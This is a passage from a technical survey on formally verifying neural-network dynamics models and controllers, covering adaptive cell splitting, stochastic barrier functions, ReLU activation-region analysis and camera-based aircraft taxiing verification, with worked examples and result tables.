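The first factor is large if the outcome from C is still undecided, and the second is large if it is unclear how often runs arrive in C. Their product is small if either factor is small, and the cell is then not split. For example, a cell from which success is almost certain stays large even if many uncertain edges lead to it. This score puts small cells where the proof is incomplete, whereas the entropy rule for the handwriting models put them where sampled runs were dense. The score does not account for how likely a run is to visit B,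 so it can add cells in unimportant regions.

Each split halves a cell along one coordinate, so that the new cells are still boxes, as the formula for g requires. The choice of coordinate affects how much the split helps. In one example, the map is f(x, y) = (1.5x, 0.5y), and the noise has standard deviation 1 in both coordinates. The source cell is the unit square centred on (0, 0), and the target is the unit square centred on (2, 0).

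| Source cell | Probability of landing in the target |
|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.4% to 7.1% |
| Split along x, half nearer the target | 2.3% to 7.1% |
| Split along x, other half | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Split along y, either half | 0.4% to 7.1% |

Splitting along y doubles the number of cells without narrowing this interval. Most of the uncertainty comes from x, which the map stretches.

Adams and colleagues choose the coordinate in a similar way. They apply the linear bounds of every action to the edges of the cell, divide each edge's new length by its old length, and split along the coordinate with the largest ratio. In the example, the ratios are 1.5 for x and 0.5 for y, so the split is along x.

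Because the rule uses a ratio, it ignores how long the side is. If the network is nearly linear around the cell, the rule would keep splitting the same coordinate and produce thinner and thinner slices. α,β-CROWN's rule for splitting inputs avoids this by multiplying the coefficient by the side's length.

### Results on three systems

Adams and colleagues ran three case studies on a laptop. The last row of the table follows from the volume of each domain, the number of cells and the noise.

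| | Two variables | Car, three variables | Five variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Network layers and neurons per layer | 3 × 20 | 4 × 50 | 5 × 100 |
| Final number of cells | 1,500 | about 10,000 | about 15,000 |
| Total time | 65 seconds | 36 minutes | 2 hours |
| Width of an average cell, in standard deviations of the noise | 0.23 | 0.58 | 1.0 |

Adams and colleagues counted a starting cell as certified if the guaranteed probability of completing the task was at least 95%. For the car, the final bounds were tight. The small cells were mostly in critical places such as the corners of the obstacle, while cells in regions with a clear outcome kept their original size. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest cells would have had about five times as many cells. Because the number of intervals grows with the square of the number of cells, it would have had about 25 times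 as many intervals. But they give no running time for the uniform grid, and the adaptive method has to solve the game again after every round.

The two-variable system had to visit two goals while avoiding obstacles, and the five-variable system had to reach one goal. The bounds for the five-variable system showed that the strategy either almost always or almost never succeeds from a large part of the domain. Building the probability intervals took an hour and a half of the two-hour computation.

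The last row of the table shows how the number of variables limits the method. With more variables, the cells are coarser relative to the noise. The five-variable system would need more than 20 million cells for them to be as fine as the two-variable system's.

### Cells much wider than the noise

The method did much worse on a cart that balances a pole. *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (ten Voorde, 2024) used a uniform grid of 25,600 cells for four state variables. In the first experiment, one controller had to bring the system into a target region within 20 steps. The method certified none of the slow-moving starting states that ten Voorde examined, although simulated runs of the network succeeded almost every time from many of them.

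Ten Voorde found that the linear bounds were loose for the cart's position and the pole's angle. The small size of the noise may also have made the probability intervals less informative. The noise's standard deviation, which came from the network's prediction errors, was only 1.4 millimetres for the cart's position, while the cells were 62.5 millimetres wide. Across the four variables, the cells were between 27 and 69 standard deviations wide. If an enclosure of that size partly overlaps a target, the probability interval is close to [0, 1], so the intervals add little to a graph of may transitions. Shrinking the cells to one standard deviation wide would require about 90 billion of them.

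A second experiment combined three controllers and used even wider cells. Building the intervals took 77 minutes. Again the method certified none of the states examined, and the chosen actions showed no clear pattern. In simulation, the strategy switched erratically between controllers and missed the target. If the guaranteed probability is zero for every action, it gives no basis for choosing between them.

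### Barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function can prove safety without any graph. It gives every state a number B(x), which acts as a measure of danger and must satisfy four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state
- B(x) ≤ η at every starting state
- from any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + β

The average of B starts at no more than η and grows by at most β per step. Since an unsafe state has B ≥ 1, the probability of reaching one within N steps is at most η + βN, and the safety probability is at least

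1 − (η + βN)

We can check the barrier B(x) = x² by hand for Laurenti and Lahijanian's earlier one-variable example, x′ = x + v, where the noise v has a standard deviation of 0.1. A run starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and is safe while it stays between −1 and 1. The largest starting value of B is η = 0.25² = 0.0625. Each step's noise raises the expected value of x² by the noise variance, so β = 0.1² = 0.01. Over ten steps, the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − (0.0625 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.8375, or 83.75%.

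Laurenti and Lahijanian's best barrier, a polynomial of degree 12, reached 83.86%, and a small neural network reached 80.2%. Both beat the 75.1% that the coarse grid guaranteed, but not the 97.5% from the fine grid. They list only 0.1% for a polynomial of degree 2, so their optimiser evidently did not find x².

β is a single number for the whole safe set, so the bound adds the worst state's increase at every step. Improving the barrier therefore need not make the bound converge to the true probability, unlike refining the grid.

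Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, searched for polynomial barriers of degree 4 for neural dynamics models. They still cut the safe set into cells, but only to obtain linear bounds on the network in each cell. There are no transitions to compute, and each cell instead adds a constraint to one large optimisation problem. These are some of their results:

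| Model | State variables | Cells | Guaranteed safety | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 1 layer of 64 neurons | 2 | 120 | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| Pendulum, 5 layers of 64 | 2 | 1,920 | 49.2% | 6 |
| Cart-pole, 1 layer of 128 | 4 | 3,840 | 59.9% | 225 |
| Husky robot, 2 layers of 256 | 4 | 4,800 | 38.4% | 401 |
| Husky robot, 1 layer of 512 | 5 | 1,728 | 0% | 171 |

The published values of β fit the formula only for N = 1, unless they are already totals over all steps. The percentages may therefore describe a single step.

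When the guarantee fell short of 95%, Mazouz and colleagues added a correcting input in the cells where B could rise too much. With enough cells, this raised the guarantee to about 95% for every model. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) replaces the polynomial with a trained network and checks the conditions by bound propagation.

Barriers work well for a plain safety question when a rough guarantee is enough, especially if the dynamics are simple enough to need no cells. The car's task also requires reaching a goal, and the two-variable task requires visiting two goals. Abstractions are routinely used for such tasks, but few researchers have extended barriers to such tasks.

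### Intervals estimated from data

Some later work builds interval Markov decision processes for systems whose equations are unknown. It uses samples instead of the network verifier, and its results hold only with a stated confidence. For the tool *DARSY* (2026), this confidence is the probability that all the intervals are correct at once. If they are, the computed value is a lower bound on the probability of success.

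Such methods can still produce spurious transitions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a construction that uses a Lipschitz constant to enlarge reachable sets. Some of the resulting probability intervals have a lower bound of zero and belong to transitions that never occur in the data.

In the car model, an action selects the same controller everywhere in a cell. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), an action stands for a rule that chooses the control input from the exact state, so two states in one cell can receive different inputs.

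### A grid in an autoencoder's latent space

Another way to use fewer cells is to reduce the number of variables before building the grid. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* does this with an encoder, a network that compresses a state x into a shorter code z. The cells divide the space of codes, called the latent space.

Compression can make the next step ambiguous. In one example from the paper, the dynamics are x′ = x + y and y′ = 0.1x − y, and the code is z = x + y, so the next code is 1.1x. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the code 1, but the first moves to 1.1 and the second to 0. Each code therefore has a set of possible next codes, and a sound graph must cover the whole set.

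The method restricts the encoder so that this set is always connected. It then learns the latent dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model with error bounds, and adds an extra input that ranges over the possible next codes. It computes the edges from the predicted sets, widened by the error bounds. To be conservative, it enlarges obstacles and shrinks goals when mapping them into the latent space.

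| System | Reduced to | Time to build the graph | Share of the latent space proved to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 2 | 8 minutes | 100% |
| 6 variables | 2 | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 6 variables, with an obstacle | 2 | 70 minutes | 47% |
| 26 variables | 2 | 104 minutes | 48% |

A direct abstraction of the six-variable system ran for 51 minutes and proved the claim only for states already in the goal. In the three-variable system, a grid built from data had false self-loops in the slow-moving variables, which blocked the proof. The encoder mixed slow and fast variables, so every code moved far enough to leave its cell.

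The system with 26 variables is a robot with two position coordinates and 24 distance readings. With ten divisions per variable, a direct grid would have 10²⁶ cells. But the obstacles stay in place, so the position determines all the readings, and the system has only two degrees of freedom. The result shows that the method can find this kind of dependence among variables, but it is not evidence that 26 independent variables could be reduced to two.

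The guarantee is also weaker than a network verifier's. It holds with at least 99.99% confidence rather than certainty, because the method maps regions by sampling, and it depends on assumptions about how smooth the unknown dynamics are. The edges are may transitions, which show possible moves without giving their probabilities. The paper leaves noise and the choice of controllers, both of which the car model includes, as open problems.

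## An oscillator and a pendulum: cells cut along ReLU activation regions

The cells in the earlier cases followed a grid, the density of sampled runs or a learned code. A ReLU network also divides the state space into activation regions, on which linear bounds are exact.

### One affine map per region

Once we fix which neurons are on, every layer of a ReLU network is affine, and so is the whole network:

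f(x) = Jx + c

The matrix J and the vector c depend only on the weights and on the pattern of on and off neurons. Under a fixed pattern, the input of each hidden neuron is also an affine function of the state. Each neuron therefore adds one linear inequality, which requires its input to be at least 0 if the neuron is on and at most 0 if it is off. The activation region is the set of states that satisfy all these inequalities, which is a convex polyhedron {x : Ax ≤ b}. On a border between two regions, the switching neuron's input is 0, so both affine maps give the same result there.

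Between 0 and 1, the regions of the tent network are its two straight pieces, [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1].

### Marching from region to region

N neurons have 2ᴺ possible patterns, but most usually occur at no state. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) finds the ones that do occur by moving from each region to its neighbours. Two chained copies of the tent network, f(f(x)), are enough to show the steps. The chained network has neurons p₁ and q₁ for the first time step, and p₂ and q₂ for the second.

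The algorithm starts at any state inside a region, say x = 0.2. There p₁ and p₂ are on, while q₁ and q₂ are off, which gives four inequalities:

x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0.5, 1.2x ≥ 0, 1.2x ≤ 0.5

Some of these inequalities are redundant. To test one, the algorithm drops it and solves a linear program to find how far the others let x move in that direction. Without x ≤ 0.5, x can still rise only to 5/12, so x ≤ 0.5 is redundant and the region is [0, 5/12]. In larger networks, a quick check with bounding boxes can find up to 90% of the redundant inequalities before the algorithm solves any linear programs.

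Crossing the face at 5/12 turns q₂ on and leads to the region [5/12, 1/2]. Crossing 1/2 turns q₁ on, which changes the first step from 1.2x to 1.2 − 1.2x. The inequality for q₂ therefore becomes 1.2 − 1.2x ≥ 0.5, so the next region is [1/2, 7/12]. Crossing 7/12 turns q₂ off again and leads to the last region, [7/12, 1]. Only four of the 16 patterns occur.

To cross a face, the algorithm must determine which neurons to flip. Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron can change only if its input is 0 along the whole face. If the input is positive at a point inside the face, it stays positive just beyond the face, by continuity. Neurons whose inequalities do not define the face may also need flipping. Suppose a later layer contained the neuron ReLU(q₁). Its input is 0 throughout the region where q₁ is off, so it adds no face there, but it switches on together with q₁. The algorithm therefore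 works through the layers in order and recomputes the inequality of every neuron that could change.

The search adds each new pattern to a queue and ends when the queue is empty. It finds every region because shared faces connect them all.

### Exact sets forward and backward

The successor set of a region follows directly from its affine map. If J is invertible, it is

{y : AJ⁻¹(y − c) ≤ b}

If J is not invertible, the algorithm computes the set by projecting a polyhedron, which takes more computation. The successor set of a larger cell is the union of the sets for its pieces.

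Going backward requires no inverse. For a target {y : Gy ≤ h}, the part of the preimage inside the region consists of the states with

Ax ≤ b and G(Jx + c) ≤ h

In the tent network, the preimage of M is [5/18, 1/2] in the left region and [1/2, 13/18] in the right one. These two intervals together contain M, so every state in M moves to a state in M. This proves without any graph that M is invariant.

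The algorithm completes one region at a time, so it can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe state. Vincent and Schwager tested one safety property on four of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. For the two networks that violate the property, the algorithm found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while an exact method that works layer by layer took 5 to 7 seconds. For the two that satisfy it, the algorithm had to search every region and took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

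An earlier paper of the same name, by Vincent and Schwager (2020), applied the method to a damped pendulum. The model has 12 neurons, so the chain for 50 steps has 600. Finding all 2,781 regions of the chain and their successor sets took 87 seconds. Every state with an angle within 90° of the resting position and a speed of at most 90° per second is within these limits after 50 steps, though this does not show that it stays within them in between. The preimage of a small box around the resting position revealed a fault in the model. Only runs that start at positive angles end in the box, whereas the real pendulum behaves the same on both sides.

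### The oscillator

The van der Pol oscillator, run backward in time, follows the equations

ẋ₁ = −x₂

ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂(x₁² − 1)

where the dots mean rates of change. Runs that start inside a certain closed curve spiral into the origin. The inside of the curve is the origin's region of attraction, the set of states whose runs converge to it. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons to predict the state 0.1 seconds ahead, and found 248 activation regions.

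A fixed point satisfies Jx + c = x, so they looked for one in each region by solving this linear system and checking that the solution lies in the region. A fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of J have magnitude below 1. Around the stable point near the origin, they built a small invariant polygon from which every run converges. Its preimages over 5, 10 and up to 30 steps are larger regions of attraction that approach the true curve as the number of steps grows. Each of these regions is valid for the network, so stopping early only gives a smaller one.

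The network for ten steps has 33,946 regions, and searching all of them took 16 minutes. If the preimage is known to be connected, the search can start inside it and expand only from regions that intersect it. This reduced the search to 2,735 regions and one minute.

The preimage of a connected set is connected if the network is a homeomorphism, meaning it is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Vincent and Schwager use the matrices J to test whether it is one. For each r from 1 to the number of variables, they compute the determinant of the first r rows and columns of J in every region. The network is a homeomorphism if, for each r, these determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions. With two variables, the test requires the top-left entry of J to have the same nonzero sign in all regions, and likewise the full determinant. Chaining homeomorphisms gives another homeomorphism,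 so checking the 248 one-step regions is enough for any number of steps.

The tent network fails the test because its slopes have opposite signs. The two-step preimage of [0, 0.144] is the union of [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1]. A search from the left piece would stop at the region [5/12, 1/2], which does not intersect the preimage, and miss the right piece. Missing it would make the result unsound if the target were an obstacle, but would only make the proved set smaller for a region of attraction.

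The test can also reject an invertible network, such as a rotation by 90°, because the top-left entry of its matrix is 0. Vincent and Schwager were surprised by how many of their trained models passed. Short time steps are a likely reason so many passed, because the state changes little in one step, so J is close to the identity matrix, for which all the determinants are 1.

### The pendulum with a motor

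The second model describes a pendulum with a motor at its pivot that can apply up to 5 newton-metres of torque in either direction. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 9.81 newton-metres, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 31° of upright or of hanging straight down. The network has three inputs (angle, speed and torque) and 217 activation regions.

Vincent and Schwager looked for a control invariant set, in which every state has some permitted torque that keeps the next state in the set. They passed the affine maps to MPT3, a toolbox for piecewise-affine systems. MPT3 starts with the whole domain and repeatedly removes the states from which no torque leads back into the remaining set. After 61 rounds and ten hours, there were no more states to remove. The final set consists of 958 polyhedra, which form three separate parts.

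In the middle part, the motor can keep the pendulum from falling all the way down. In each of the outer parts, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum back up but can stop it from passing through the lowest point, which counts as leaving the domain. A method that looks for a single convex set could not find all three.

This calculation may never end, since each round can remove a smaller piece than the last. Stopping it early would give no guarantee, because the remaining set could still contain states that every torque drives out. On a finite graph, the same procedure always ends because every round removes at least one node.

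### Planning for a system with unknown equations

*Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (Chung, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses the regions to plan manoeuvres, such as drifting a car sideways into a parking space. Its network takes a few settings, including the speed at which the drift begins, and predicts the car's position at every tenth of a second until it stops. The network predicts the whole path at once, so its predictions don't have to be chained.

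To allow for errors in the network, the planner first shrinks the goal and enlarges the obstacles. In each region, it then computes which starting positions and settings lead to the goal and excludes those whose paths could hit an obstacle. It can stop at the first region that contains a safe plan. In simulation, it took an average of 3.1 seconds to find one using networks with 68 regions and 1.9 seconds using those with 203. Chung and colleagues think the search is faster with the larger network because that network is more accurate, so more of its regions contain safe plans.

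Every plan tested succeeded, including one that a physical model car repeated ten times. But the guarantee for the car assumes that the network's error never exceeds the largest error found in a sample. The search time also depends heavily on the starting region, ranging from 1.4 to 165.5 seconds for a simulated boat.

### Do activation regions make good cells?

None of these applications needs a finite abstraction. The regions could serve as the cells of one, but the tent network shows that they can be a poor choice. Its two regions, [0, 0.5) and [0.5, 1], each have successors from 0 to about 0.6, so each has an edge to itself and an edge to the other. All four edges correspond to real transitions, and the graph proves that runs stay between 0 and 1. But every sequence of the two regions is a path, so the graph proves nothing more about where runs go. The three-cell grid with exact enclosures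 is enough to prove that M is invariant.

Many of these paths are spurious. For example, no run goes left, right, left, left. A run that crosses from the left region to the right one lands below 0.6, so its next state is above 0.48. If that state is on the left, the following state is above 0.57 and therefore on the right again.

Exact bounds do not help here, because the problem is where the cells end. The border of a region lies where some neuron's input is 0, which depends only on the weights leading into that neuron. The edge of a successor set also depends on the later layers. Training adjusts the weights to make accurate predictions, which does not force those edges to fall on region borders. In the tent network, the border at 0.5 maps to 0.6, then to 0.48 and 0.576, and none of these is a border.

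The regions can also be too large. The oscillator has 248 regions, about as many as a 16 × 16 grid has cells, and its time step is only 0.1 seconds, so many regions probably have self-loops. These would prevent proofs of progress, as they did on the coarse grid for the mountain car.

### Why repeated splitting need not end

We could try to repair the graph by splitting regions until every edge is a must edge. In the tent network, states on either side of 5/12 move to different regions, so we cut there, and likewise at 7/12. The new borders have preimages of their own, which require further cuts. The number of cells grows from 2 to 4, 8 and 14. The borders include

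0.5/1.2, 0.5/1.2², 0.5/1.2³, …

which are all different, so the splitting never ends.

The cells after each round are the activation regions of a longer chain of networks. The first round produces the four regions of f(f(x)). For the oscillator, nine rounds would turn the 248 regions into the 33,946 regions of the ten-step network.

Splitting ends if, after some fixed number of steps, all runs are in an invariant set that lies inside one region. They then stay in that region and need no further cuts. The damped pendulum may be close to this case, since its 50-step chain has far fewer regions than the oscillator's 10-step chain, although its network is also smaller.

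### Combining regions with other borders

A better option is to cut the activation regions along the borders that matter for the property, just as the car model's grid had to follow the borders of goals and obstacles. If the property concerns M, this means cutting the tent's two regions at 1/3 and 2/3. The resulting four cells are L, the two halves of M, and R. Both halves of M lead only into M, so the graph proves that M is invariant.

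Questions about progress usually need finer cells, which a grid can provide. The intersection of a grid cell with an activation region is again a polyhedron with a single affine map. An edge from such a piece {x : Ax ≤ b} to a cell {y : Gy ≤ h} is real exactly when some x satisfies

Ax ≤ b and G(Jx + c) ≤ h

One linear program decides this, except for contact exactly on a border. It needs no box, so it avoids the false edges that boxes cause. To check for a must edge, we maximise each row of G(Jx + c) over the piece and compare each maximum with the matching entry of h.

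We can keep each grid cell as one node, rather than making each piece a node, and give the cell an edge wherever at least one of its pieces has one. For the tent network, this gives the original three cells with their five real edges, instead of four cells with eight edges. The activation regions make the bounds exact, and the grid determines how detailed the graph is. The local handwriting networks had a similar separation between regions and cells.

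### How the number of regions grows

Vincent and Schwager give Nⁿ as a rough estimate of the number of regions, for N neurons and n inputs. The counts that they and Chung and colleagues report are well below it:

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Nⁿ | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, one step | 2 | 40 | 1,600 | 248 |
| Oscillator, ten steps | 2 | 400 | 160,000 | 33,946 |
| Damped pendulum, 50 steps | 2 | 600 | 360,000 | 2,781 |
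| Drifting car, smallest network | 2 | 24 | 576 | 68 |
| Drifting car, largest network | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 203 |
| Boat | 3 | 32 | 32,768 | 611 |

The estimate does not account for the size of the domain or how often later steps revisit the same few regions. Vincent and Schwager know of no method that accurately predicts the number of regions without listing them. Their largest model, of a taxiing aircraft, has 93,298 regions.

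More inputs still make the problem much harder. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) checked trained barrier functions for continuous-time systems in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. They listed only the regions that meet the barrier's zero level, because the proof depends only on those regions. Checking a network with 128 neurons and two inputs took under four minutes. A network with 48 neurons and four inputs took more than six hours, and one with 24 neurons and six inputs took almost nine. These times include the checks inside each region, and the systems differ, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

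Faster enumeration helps in practice. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) processes separate branches of the search in parallel and lists regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. It proves that a system is stable using the regions of a trained Lyapunov function, which must decrease along every run. The paper also proves that checking such functions is co-NP-complete, so the worst case is about as hard as for the 3-SAT networks.

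Another way to limit the growth is to treat only some neurons exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* applies its triangle score to the undecided neurons of all layers and time steps together. It then treats only a chosen number of them exactly, so the result is an enclosure.

### Networks with smooth activations

Exact regions, on which the network is affine, exist only if the activation function is piecewise linear, so a tanh network has none. Ren and colleagues note that their condition also covers leaky ReLU and PReLU, which have a small or trainable slope where ReLU is flat.

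One can replace a smooth system with a ReLU network and account for the error. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) proves a bound on this error, using linear bound propagation and local linear approximations of the system. Each polytope of the ReLU network can then serve as a state of a finite-state machine. As with the handwriting models, every successor set has to grow by the error bound to keep the graph sound for the original system. Yarbrough and colleagues avoid the replacement in their stability proofs by checking a piecewise linear Lyapunov function against the exact smooth dynamics inside each region.

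### Graphs of observed activation patterns

*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) builds a transition graph directly on the activation patterns of recurrent networks in which only some units use ReLU. The nodes are the patterns that a simulated run visits, and the edges are the transitions it makes. The graph is therefore not sound, but it is meant to help people understand the learned dynamics.

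To simplify the graph, Tamura and Tanaka replace selected ReLU units with linear ones. This removes the borders those units create and merges the regions on either side. They do not merge two regions that contain different fixed points, because an affine map has at most one isolated fixed point. A model with five isolated fixed points, each inside a region, therefore needs at least five regions. Making a unit linear also changes the model's predictions, so they retrain the model afterward.

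Their larger models of one chaotic circuit have ten ReLU units, so at most 1,024 patterns. On a bounded domain, solving about a million linear programs of the kind described above would determine whether each possible edge exists and make the graph sound. Merging nodes would then require no retraining, because a merged node that keeps all the original nodes' edges preserves soundness, though it can add spurious paths.

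## Aircraft taxiing by camera: composing and unrolling the loop

An aircraft taxiing along a runway has only two state variables, its offset p from the centreline and its heading error θ, but its controller works from camera pictures. Even a picture of 8 × 16 grey pixels has 128 numbers, so a grid over pictures with ten divisions per pixel would have 10¹²⁸ cells. Nor is there a formula for the pictures a camera can take from a given state, because they also depend on things outside the state, such as the aircraft's distance along the runway.

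*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) avoided both problems by training a generator, a network that turns a state into a picture. The generator and the controller together form one network that maps the state to a steering angle, and the equations of motion then give the next state. The whole loop is therefore a dynamics model with two state variables, few enough to cover the state space with a grid.

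### The loop and its graph

The equations of motion are

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

with a speed v of 5 m/s, a distance L of 5 m between the front and back wheels, and a time step Δt of 0.05 seconds. Once per second, a perception network estimates the offset and the heading error from a new picture. The controller then sets the steering angle, in degrees, to

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

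where p̂ (in metres) and θ̂ (in degrees) are the estimates, and holds it for 20 time steps. With correct estimates, an aircraft that is 5 m off the centreline and points straight ahead steers at −3.7°. After one second it has turned by 3.7° and is 15 cm closer to the centreline.

Katz and colleagues used 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale. They trained the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and the generator learns to make this harder. They then trained a smaller, fully connected network to imitate the generator, because verifiers handle such networks more easily. This smaller network and the controller together form a ReLU network with eight layers.

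The generator has two more inputs, called latent variables, which range from −0.8 to 0.8 and vary the picture generated for a given state. A cell's successor set must cover every latent value, just as it must cover every permitted control input in a model with control inputs.

The grid has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each 17 cm wide in offset and 0.47° high in heading. Katz and colleagues bounded the steering angle in each cell with a network verifier, computed a box of next states from the equations of motion, and drew the edges. They used the graph to prove two properties:

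- The aircraft stays on the runway, meaning that its offset never exceeds 10 m.
- The controller steers the aircraft toward the centreline, so that the set of reachable cells shrinks to an invariant set.

For the second property, the starting set contained all states with an offset of at most 10 m and a heading error of at most 10°. The reachable cells stopped changing after 16 seconds. The first property cannot hold from all of these states, because an aircraft 10 m from the centreline and pointing outward leaves the runway whatever the controller does.

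### Pictures that the generator cannot produce

The proofs cover only the pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore add a recall measure, which estimates how well the generated pictures cover the plausible ones. Recall matters more than realism for soundness, because unrealistic pictures may add spurious transitions to the graph, but if the generator cannot produce some real picture, the graph may lack a transition that the real aircraft makes.

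In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this gap by explicitly assuming that every real picture differs by at most ε from some picture the generator can produce for the same state. They prove that, under this assumption, it is enough to verify the controller on all pictures within ε of a generated one. With 8 × 16 pixels, this adds 128 inputs to each step. Linear bounds can handle that many, but splitting the input box along each of them is infeasible.

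To save computation, Ma and colleagues verify a random sample of N starting states instead of a whole grid, while still covering all latent values. If a share s of the sample passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a random start is safe is at least

s − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

With 1,000 starts that all pass, this gives 94.8% at 99% confidence. They trained their taxiing generator on 20,000 pictures.

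Better generators also narrow the gap. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained one by plain regression, without a second network. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, its typical pixel error on unseen taxiing pictures was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for Katz and colleagues' generator, which is about the same size in parameters. For a driving scene, they replaced the abstract latent variables with the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so the guarantee covers a range of conditions that people can name. However, the pixel errors are averages over simulated pictures, and a proof for the real camera needs a bound on the worst error.

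### Two sources of false edges

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) examines why the taxiing graph contains so many spurious transitions and paths. It distinguishes one-step error, which makes the box of next states too large, from multi-step error, which comes from rounding each box out to whole cells.

One-step error arises because Katz and colleagues bound the steering angle separately from the motion. The verifier returns a range for φ without showing which state produces which angle. The upper bound on θ′ therefore combines the highest θ in the cell with the highest φ, even though the controller outputs a lower φ when θ is higher.

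A rough calculation shows the size of this error. Suppose the perception network is always right, and approximate tan φ by φ, which is accurate for small angles. Across one cell, φ varies by 0.74 × 0.17 + 0.44 × 0.47 ≈ 0.33°. Adding this to the cell's own height gives a box 0.80° high after one second. But substituting the formula for φ into the equation of motion gives

θ′ ≈ θ − 0.74p − 0.44θ = 0.56θ − 0.74p

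which varies by only 0.39° across the cell. The box is therefore twice as high as it needs to be, even before the latent variables add to it. Interval propagation made the same mistake in the tent network when it bounded the two neurons separately.

Multi-step error is the error from rounding, which adds at most two cell widths per step in the width recurrence. It remains even if every box is as tight as possible.

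### Composing the loop into one network

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues compose the generator, the controller and the equations of motion, and bound the next state directly. They do this in two ways.

The simpler way is to append the equations of motion to the network as a last layer, so that a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can bound the state through the whole step. This failed for the aircraft because the equations contain tan φ, where φ is the steering angle. The tool supports tan, but its initial bounds on φ can extend beyond 90°, and then tan φ has no finite bound.

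Their alternative is nnenum's exact analysis with star sets, which keep track of how each output depends on the inputs. For the equations of motion, Cai and colleagues replace the sine and the tangent with straight lines around a centre point and add a proven bound on the error. For the tangent, this bound is the largest value of

tan φ (1 + tan² φ)(φ − φ*)²

over the range of φ, where φ* is the centre and the difference is in radians. If φ ranges from 2° to 8°, the heading after one second is off by at most 0.023°, a twentieth of a cell. The resulting sets can be slanted, and intersecting them directly with the cells avoids the false edges that a box would cause.

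Analyzing the network exactly takes much more computation than bounding it. One could instead replace the network with linear pieces and add an error margin, if one can prove the margin is large enough. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs for the joined taxiing network among the benchmarks for the 2026 verification competition.

### Unrolling several steps

Composition does not affect multi-step error, so Cai and colleagues reduce it by chaining m copies of the loop into one deeper network and rounding to cells only after the last copy. Each copy has its own latent variables because the picture can change from step to step. With two latent variables per copy, a two-step chain of the taxiing loop has six inputs instead of four.

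Rounding less often gives fewer reachable cells on the tent network's 30-cell grid. Starting from the cell [1/6, 1/5), rounding at every step gave seven reachable cells after four steps. If we round only at every second step, the cell's states lie between 0.24 and 0.288 after two steps, a range that touches two cells. After two more steps, the states from those two cells lie between 0.336 and 0.432. This range touches the same three cells as the exact set of reachable states.

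A graph whose edges all span m steps cannot prove safety on its own, because it skips the steps in between. With m = 2, an aircraft could leave the runway at step 1 and return by step 2, and no edge would show this. The algorithm therefore also computes enclosures for 1, 2, …, m − 1 steps ahead from each set of cells and checks them for unsafe states. This covers every step k, because k = qm + r for some r smaller than m. Some path of q edges leads to a cell that contains the aircraft's state at step qm, and the enclosure for r steps ahead of that cell contains its state at step k.

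Cai and colleagues compared three methods on the taxiing system: the baseline of Katz and colleagues, one composed step with star sets, and two unrolled steps with star sets.

| | Baseline | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reached from one sample cell after one step | 18 | 13 | – |
| Cells reached from it after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final invariant set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
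| Seconds until the set stops changing | 22 | 22 | 26 |
| Hours of computation | not given | 51 | 3,955 |

The baseline's invariant set is 175% larger than that of the two-step method. Composition removed 278 of the extra cells, and unrolling removed another 143. (Katz and colleagues' own figure for the baseline's convergence was 16 seconds, not 22.)

On the standard grid, all three methods prove the aircraft converges toward the centreline, so the improvement matters only in harder cases. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells and started with offsets of up to 9 m, the reachable cells of both the baseline and the one-step method extended past the runway's edge after 3 seconds. Only the two-step method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less trained controller, which converges more slowly, the baseline failed after 15 seconds, but both new methods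 succeeded.

### Emergency braking

The other test system is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its state is its distance d to the vehicle and its speed v. A grid of 100 × 100 cells covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, so each cell spans 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s. The controller sets the braking 20 times per second, based on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. A convolutional version of the generator and controller uses grey pictures, and a transformer version uses colour pictures, which have 24 times as many values as the aircraft's pictures.

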